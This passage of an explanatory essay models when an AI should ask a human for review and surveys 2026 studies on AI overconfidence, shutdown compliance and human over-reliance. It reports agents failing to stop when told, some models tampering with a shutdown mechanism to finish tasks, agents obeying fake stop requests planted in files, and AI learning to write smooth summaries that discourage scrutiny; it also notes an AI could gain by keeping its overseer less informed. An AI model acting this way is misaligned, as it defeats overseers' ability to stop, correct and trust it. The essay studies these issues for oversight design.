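The best plans above require the human to know the AI's plan and to draw the right conclusion when the AI waits. Garber and colleagues also study a human who looks only at her own evidence and infers nothing from the AI's choice. They cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate in advance reasoned only one or two steps about each other.

Giving such a human better information can lower the payoff. Suppose there are three equally likely situations and the AI is equally likely to have code A or code B.

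| Situation | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the user can recognise only situation 3, she allows the code in the other two, where it gains 1/4 on average. The AI drops code B and waits for her decision on code A, for an average payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If she can tell all three situations apart, she also stops the code in situation 2, where it loses 1/2 on average. She doesn't consider that the AI could be asking only about code A, which gains 2 there. The AI's best option is then to wait for her decision on both codes, which lowers the average payoff to 1/3. An AI that served her interests would therefore have a reason to keep her less informed.

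### The robot and the damaged rack

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust it or step in. Neither has private information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps these choices, but only the human knows her values and only the AI knows how good its proposal is. Tong works out how much harm can result when the human ignores what the AI's decision to ask implies.

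The main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors can detect a damaged bracket that the operator cannot see from the floor. If the rack is sound, retrieving the item is worth 430 to her on average. If it is unsound, the stack will probably topple into the aisle, and she loses 840 on average. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the rack is unsound. Stopping the robot is worth 0.

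The robot doesn't know how much the operator would mind an accident. It thinks she is equally likely to be the type just described or a type who would lose nothing from the retrieval even if the rack were unsound. The robot can ask her first or act at once, in which case she cannot stop it. Asking costs 100 whatever she decides.

Suppose the operator is the type who would be harmed. Before hearing from the robot, she expects the retrieval to be worth

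0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49,

so she would let it go ahead. She would stop it only if her credence that the rack is unsound were above 430/(430 + 840), or about 0.34. This is the break-even threshold seen from the other side, since she needs to be at least 66% confident that the rack is sound and she is 70% confident.

Now suppose the robot has found that the rack is unsound. If it asks and she is the type who would be harmed, stopping the retrieval saves 840. Let b be the robot's credence that she is that type. Asking is worthwhile when

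b × 840 > 100,

which means b must be above about 0.12. The chance that a rack is unsound doesn't affect this threshold, because the robot already knows the state of this one.

With b at 0.5, asking about an unsound rack gains 420 − 100 = 320 on average. Racks are unsound 30% of the time, so the gain is 0.3 × 320 = 96 per retrieval, averaged over both types of operator and both states of the rack. This assumes the operator understands that the robot asks only about unsound racks, so she becomes certain of the danger when it asks.

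If she treats the request as a formality, she still thinks the rack is probably sound and lets the retrieval go ahead. The robot expects this, so it doesn't spend 100 on asking. The stack then probably falls, even though the robot knows about the danger and shares her aims, and she would have stopped the retrieval if she had known what the robot knew. The table shows the results for an operator who would be harmed.

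| What happens if the rack is unsound | Payoff if sound | Payoff if unsound | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't ask | 430 | −840 | 49 |
| It asks and she stops it | 430 | −100 | 271 |
| It asks and she lets it go ahead | 430 | −940 | 19 |

An operator who ignores what requests imply can do better when more racks are unsound. When 30% are unsound, she allows the retrieval if asked, so the robot's warnings are useless and her average payoff is 49. If 35% were unsound and she knew this, she would expect the retrieval to lose 14.5, so she would stop it if asked. The robot would therefore ask about unsound racks, and her average payoff would rise to 0.65 × 430 − 0.35 × 100 = 244.5.

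Tong describes the same problem in software. An AI coding agent finds that a change it has proposed would expose a hidden bug and cause login failures. The chief executive supervising the agent cannot read the code and expects the change to be worthwhile on the whole.

### How repeated rounds can correct the mistake

If the same robot and operator face the same kind of retrieval again, and the hazard persists, she can learn from what happens. In the warehouse, one retrieval is enough. An unsound rack leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time, and a sound one never does, so either accident proves that the rack is unsound. In the other 10% of retrievals from an unsound rack, the pick looks normal but the rack is unstable afterwards. This outcome is twice as likely with an unsound rack as with a sound one, so it raises her credence that the rack is unsound from 30% to about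 46%, which is also above the threshold of 0.34. She will be willing to step in next time, but the average loss from learning this way is 840.

Learning takes longer when the fault is harder to notice. Tong measures the operator's credence in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the rack is unsound divided by the probability that it is sound. Let L be the distance from her starting point to her threshold, η the average amount that one outcome adds when the rack is unsound, and M the most that one outcome can add. The average number of retrievals she must see before she is willing to intervene is then between

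L/η and (L + M)/η.

Suppose she starts with a credence of 5% and the fault raises the accident rate only from 10% to 20%. With the same threshold of 0.34, she would need about 51 to 67 retrievals on average.

The robot can speed this up by asking even when it knows she will let the action go ahead. In this part of the model, she ignores the request in her current decision but takes it into account afterwards. If the robot asks only about unsound racks, one request makes her certain of the danger by the next round. If the rack is unsound, an operator who would be harmed then loses 940 in the first round and 100 in each later round, instead of 840 in every round.

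If b is above 0.12/γ, where γ is how much the next round counts relative to this one, asking in every such round is better than never asking. If γ is 0.9, the threshold rises only to about 0.13. Tong doesn't compare this policy with letting her learn from accidents, and leaves the best combination as an open problem. In the warehouse, the first request would be wasted, because she would be willing to intervene after one retrieval anyway. A request would be much more useful if she would otherwise need fifty retrievals.

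Repetition helps only if people can recover from the early mistakes. If the first accident is a catastrophe, the principal has to understand the request the first time.

### How to read a request for review

When an AI proposes an action, the principal should consider what it would have done if it hadn't consulted her. If it would have done nothing, the proposal is a good sign, but if it would normally have gone ahead without her, a request for review may be a warning.

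A request can be a useful warning even if the robot often asks unnecessarily. Suppose it always asks about unsound racks and sometimes asks about sound ones. Stopping every retrieval it asks about saves the operator 0.3 × 840 = 252 on average. It also loses her an average of 0.7 × 430 = 301 multiplied by the share of sound racks the robot asks about. She should therefore stop the robot when it asks if that share is below about 84%. If only 5% of racks were unsound, the share would have to be below about 10%.

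The robot's own errors reduce the value of asking. If the robot missed 20% of the unsound racks and asked the human about 10% of the sound ones, the gain would fall from 96 to about 55.

If a robot asks before every retrieval, its requests give the operator no information, so her credence stays at 30%. She lets the retrieval go ahead, and the request costs 100 for no benefit. Many permission systems work like this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

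Most of the individual actions were probably safe, so a high approval rate could be reasonable. But Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most of the requests with an automated check. The results fit Tong's account of routine requests, although users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach.

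A principal may learn more from the questions an AI chooses to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the coding agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests that it has some sense of when it is unsure, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. The agent was offering a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, and seeking approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. A principal who treated every question as a warning would often be wrong, so it would help if the AI said why it was asking.

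If the penalty for asking rose from 100 to 420, the robot would need to be 50% confident, instead of 12%, that the operator would be harmed before asking. A busy principal will therefore receive fewer warnings. When one person oversees several AI agents, each question can also delay the answers to others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows that whether an agent should ask therefore depends on more than its own uncertainty.

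An AI's good record can lead a person to intervene too rarely if she treats it as a reason to dismiss the AI's requests to be stopped. Suppose the operator now thinks there is only a 5% chance that a rack is unsound. If she ignores the robot's requests, she expects each retrieval to be worth 0.95 × 430 − 0.05 × 840 = 366.5, so she sees no reason to step in. If she stops the robot whenever it asks, and it asks only about unsound racks, each retrieval is worth 408.5 − 5 = 403.5. Her confidence in the robot is therefore a reason to believe its requests as well as to let it act when it makes none.

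The robot's silence reassures her only if she would act on a request. If the robot expects her to ignore a request, it stays silent whether or not the rack is sound, so its silence should not change her credence. If it expects her to respond by stopping the retrieval, its silence means that the rack is sound.

She could achieve this by announcing in advance that she will stop any retrieval the robot asks about. The robot would then have no reason to ask about a sound rack, since asking would lose 100 and might also forfeit the 430. The rule works even if she never calculates a probability, but it depends on the robot sharing her aims. An AI that gained from having its proposals approved would have a motive to keep quiet about the danger.

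## Whether present AI systems and overseers meet the conditions

The warehouse robot always knows when a rack is unsound, and its operator can learn to interpret its requests. Real AI systems, however, often misjudge how much they know, and their overseers often misjudge when to step in. Researchers measured both problems repeatedly in 2026, along with how often AI agents keep working after being told to stop.

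### Confidence on hard tasks

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give its probability of success for each. They dropped 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model spent up to three weeks on the other 87. Its average stated probability of success was 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%.

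| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Settling nine open conjectures is impressive, but the probabilities were poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. The order of the ratings was more useful, since a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time.

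A principal could use the model's confidence ratings to rank problems without treating them as accurate probabilities. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a solution is worth $5, so the break-even chance of success is 20%. The model rated all 87 problems above that, so it would attempt every one, spending $87 to get nine solutions worth $45. Attempting only the nine problems rated 80% or higher would have cost $9 and produced three solutions worth $15. That cut-off was chosen with hindsight and rests on three successes, so a principal would want to confirm it on new problems.

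The model also chose the problems itself, which probably made it look worse, because a list of problems that someone thinks they can solve will include many they have underestimated. But an AI that proposes its own actions selects them in the same way, so the bias matters to the principal's decision.

Coding agents are overconfident too. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% chance of success. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review of the finished work, even though the agents had less information beforehand. The differences were not always significant. Agents gave the best-calibrated estimates when told to look for bugs in the work,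 so a principal may learn more by asking what is wrong with a proposal than by asking how confident the AI is.

More reasoning doesn't seem to make agents less overconfident. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared the scores that agents predicted for themselves on long, specialised tasks with their actual scores. On average the agents predicted too high, and the amount of reasoning made virtually no difference. They also rarely questioned a specialist model weaker than themselves, even on an astronomy test where they should have answered for themselves.

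### What "95% sure" is worth

If the possible losses are large, the principal needs to know how often the AI is right when it is most confident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents. Each model answered each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full set, where it first had to find the relevant ones. Accuracy was between 83% and 89% with only the relevant documents and between 68% and 81% with the full set.

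Sánchez gives detailed results for two of the models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The table covers only answers the model rated 90 or more out of 100. The last two columns show the average value of acting on such an answer if a correct one gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1 or 9.

| Model and documents | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Value if the loss is 1 | Value if the loss is 9 |
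|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, relevant only | 97 | 94.5 | 95% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Fable 5, full set | 81 | 93.5 | 89% | 0.78 | −0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant only | 123 | 98.5 | 83% | 0.66 | −0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full set | 118 | 98.4 | 81% | 0.63 | −0.86 |

All four rows justify deferring at even stakes, but only the first does when the loss is 9. Fable 5 was well calibrated when someone had already found the right documents, so a principal who tested it that way could wrongly conclude that she should let it act on the full set of documents.

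Fable 5's shortfall on the full set may be due to chance, because the standard error with 81 answers is about 3.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's 17-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, for example when a date was in a different format, so the true gaps are probably smaller. Under the original grading, the six models gave a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of their wrong answers on the full set. Provisional corrections lowered this share to about 50%.

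If a principal checks for these mistakes by asking another company's model, that model's agreement is weaker evidence than an independent opinion would be. Sánchez found that the models tended to fail on the same questions. The average correlation between two models was 0.43 with the original grading and 0.21 with the corrected one.

Calibration also varies widely between tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two had better Brier scores than the human tester. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on a single narrow task. For five of them, stated confidence either did not predict whether an answer was correct or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The paper cites an explanation from Xie and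 colleagues that training a model to imitate examples tends to produce calibrated confidence, while training it to earn rewards makes it overconfident.

An AI that maximised expected utility with beliefs like these would also leave too few decisions to people, since an overconfident AI may overrule a principal whose judgement is better than its own.

### Forecasting against professionals

AI systems do much better at forecasting public events. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are AI programs entered by outside developers and Metaculus itself. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question that summer. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than nine times in ten. The professionals had led by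 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026).

Few principals can forecast as well as these professionals, so most would probably improve their average accuracy by relying on the best bots. They would have to choose the bots carefully, since a team of all 274 was 12 points behind the professionals. Some people may still forecast better than the bots, as four of the ten professionals ranked above every individual bot.

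These results are average scores, and two forecasters with the same average can differ widely at the threshold that matters for a given decision. Forecasting questions also suit AI systems better than many proposals do, because the questions have clear answers and developers get regular feedback. The mathematics and document studies involved longer chains of work, where one bad step can spoil the result.

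### Right once and right every time

An AI can usually get a task right and still be too unreliable to leave unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they scored from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

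Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rates are higher than in a random sample of easy questions. Most of the errors (73%) involved interpreting images, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

The gap matters because a principal who defers usually does so many times. An AI that is right 97% of the time on each step, with independent errors, completes four steps without a mistake about 89% of the time and twenty steps about 54%. A principal who watched it succeed once would have little idea how reliably it would perform over a day's work.

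People also draw the wrong conclusions from the failures they see. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found in laboratory experiments that people judge an AI as they would a person. They treat a failure on something humans find easy, or a success on something humans find hard, as strong evidence about the AI's overall ability. They may therefore reject an AI that reads contracts well because it miscounts mugs, or trust one with simple visual checks because it can prove theorems.

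### Whether agents stop when told to

The off-switch theorem describes an AI that waits because it is uncertain what people want. Present AI agents don't calculate the value of waiting before each action, so the practical question is how often they comply when someone tells them to stop. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, measured this by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and asking a model to respond as if it were the agent. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, 50 each from the benchmarks SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench and from a set of real developers' conversations with coding agents. With six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording, this came to 63,000 trials.

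The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3% on any of the three. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model that anyone can download, reached 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

The wording affected the failure rate, but not consistently. In the developers' conversations, a plain instruction to stop had the highest failure rate, at 2.7%, and a message that the task had been cancelled had the lowest, at 0.3%. On SWE-bench, the wording that failed most often was a warning that the agent had used 95% of its budget, followed by an order to terminate. One model responded to the warning by hurrying to finish the job.

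Instructions about who is asking mattered much more. In an earlier set of runs, the models had no signature to check, and no operator was named as trusted.

| Model | Failed to stop, with a signature check | Failed to stop, without one | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
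| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

All these figures are for Terminal-Bench. In the last column, the request was hidden in a file or database the agent was reading, so the right response was to ignore it. Most models that rarely ignored a real request were also easy to stop with a fake one.

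This resembles Neth's objection about misleading answers. An AI that cannot tell whether a message comes from the principal has less reason to act on it, and a signature removes some of the doubt. But the models in the signature runs were also briefly reminded that they could check the request, which could account for some of the improvement. Still, 61% of the failures in the developers' conversations came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine.

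### What shutdown tests reveal about motive

When models failed to stop, the reasons they gave were mostly more ordinary than self-preservation. On Terminal-Bench, they said the request seemed suspicious in 39% of the failures and that the task came first in 22%. On SWE-bench, they said the work was nearly finished in 14% of the failures and gave no reason in about half. In 18.5% of the failures in the developers' conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks more like confusion about the options than resistance.

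Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason may not be the real one. They also tested only goals that came from the task itself, so the results do not show how a model would behave if training had given it a hidden goal. The models also could not influence whether anyone sent the request, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever sending it would get a perfect score. In an earlier study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), models had access to the shutdown mechanism, and some tampered with it to finish a task.

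Compliance is just as hard to interpret. A model may stop because it is unsure what people want, because its training rewarded obedience, or because it recognises a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, estimated an average probability of 97.5% that the Terminal-Bench transcripts were tests. For the developers' conversations, their estimate was 43% before the shutdown request and 79% after it. A principal who only needs the AI to stop tomorrow, in a similar task, may not care why it stops, but she would need to know why to predict what it will do when the stakes or its abilities are much greater.

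Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. Four models had no failures in 3,000 trials each on the developers' conversations, but those trials came from only 50 conversations. If each conversation counts as a single case, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 6%. If the trials were independent, it would be about 0.1%.

Developers sometimes act on tests of this general kind. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

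### How people handle AI advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. An overseer who approves everything and one who rejects everything may be wrong equally often, but their mistakes need different remedies.

Most of the recent evidence is about over-reliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With the AI available, almost nobody declined. People were right about a third as often as without it, and their confidence nearly doubled. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or just saw it on the screen. When the researchers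 rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people followed the AI less and declined more often, but they still declined far less often than people without an AI.

These experiments show how people respond to bad advice, but not whether they would be better off ignoring AI. If an AI is right on nine out of ten questions of some kind, following it is sensible, but an experiment that uses only the questions it gets wrong will make everyone who follows it look foolish. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes a similar complaint about an experiment whose designers reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions. He is reluctant to call people biased for believing information designed to deceive them. The loss of "I don't know" is harder to excuse, because a principal who never feels unsure will not look for more evidence when the stakes are high.

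People may not notice how much they rely on AI. Participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) said they would use AI on 33% of a set of tasks, but the observed rate was 47%. Using it saved them no measurable time or effort.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to supervising agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for consisting largely of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments. The closest thing to a realistic test is Anthropic's experiment with a planted command, which only 13.6% of testers refused.

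### Committing to defer

One response to poor human oversight of AI is to reduce it. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) argues that people using decision-support systems mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow the AI's advice least often when it would help them most. Himmelreich argues that people who know this about themselves should commit in advance to deferring, and that if they don't, third parties are permitted to make the commitment for them.

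A worked example shows when a doctor does better by always following an AI than by deciding case by case. Half of her cases are easy and half are hard. She gets 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 90% of each right. If she always follows the AI, she is right 90% of the time. If she could recognise every hard case and follow the AI only there, she would be right 92.5% of the time. If she recognises only half of the hard cases, she is right 85% of the time and would do better to always follow the AI. Deciding case by case is better only if she recognises more than five in six of the hard cases.

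The conclusion changes if the AI also does poorly on the cases she finds hard. If it gets only 70% of them right, always following it gives 80% accuracy, and she does better using discretion once she recognises more than half of them. So before committing, she needs to know the AI's accuracy on these hard cases, which she cannot infer from a good overall record.

The commitment also prevents only one of the two mistakes, because it stops her from rejecting good advice but guarantees that she accepts bad advice. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants would have gained nothing from it. AI systems still fail at some things that people find easy, so a strict commitment would make her accept errors that an ordinary user could catch. A principal could limit the commitment to one kind of decision and keep the off switch for obvious failures, but she would then have to judge which failures are obvious.

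### Redesigning oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also observe that people oversee AI poorly, but they draw the opposite conclusion and blame the way companies build and use it. An agent produces more plans, tool calls and explanations than anyone can follow, then repeatedly asks for approval. The user gets tired, stops reading and gradually loses the skills needed to spot a mistake. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general pattern as an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in on the rare occasions when it needs help.

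They also describe how the problem could make itself worse. If developers train an AI on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the AI learns to write smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny. A principal's approval rate would then rise while her approvals became less informative.

Their remedies aim to keep the overseer's judgement independent and well practised. She could record her own view before seeing the AI's. The agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting it, rather than asking about each step. Employers could rotate staff, schedule regular work without AI, and make sure that the person approving a result does not benefit from its approval. They could also plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them.

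Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a search result is far easier than following a long plan while an agent carries it out. They also argue that better explanations won't be enough, because tired users don't read them and the explanations can be wrong. They concede that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Their position paper doesn't test whether their proposed measures work together on agents.

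The two proposals are partly about different systems. Himmelreich discusses decision-support systems, which often give one recommendation per case, so an institution can compare thousands of recommendations with the outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues discuss agents whose possible actions nobody can list in advance. The overconfidence found in the studies above is a reason not to commit to deferring to agents in every case, though it does not show that a person would catch the agents' mistakes.

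They also disagree about whether the overseer's judgement is worth preserving. An overseer who always defers gets less practice and may end up, as in the earlier example, with nothing to add to the AI's prediction. Committing to defer could therefore become the right policy because she had followed it. People who expect the AI to keep improving may accept that, but those who expect to need a human check later have a reason to keep her in practice now, even at some loss.

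Planted errors can help quantify this. Suppose one agent action in a hundred is dangerous and would lose 100, and reviewing an action takes overseer time worth 0.3. If the overseer catches 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, each review prevents an average loss of 0.136, which is less than the value of the time it takes. For review to be worthwhile, she would have to catch at least 30%, or review actions in batches so that the time spent on each was worth less than 0.136.
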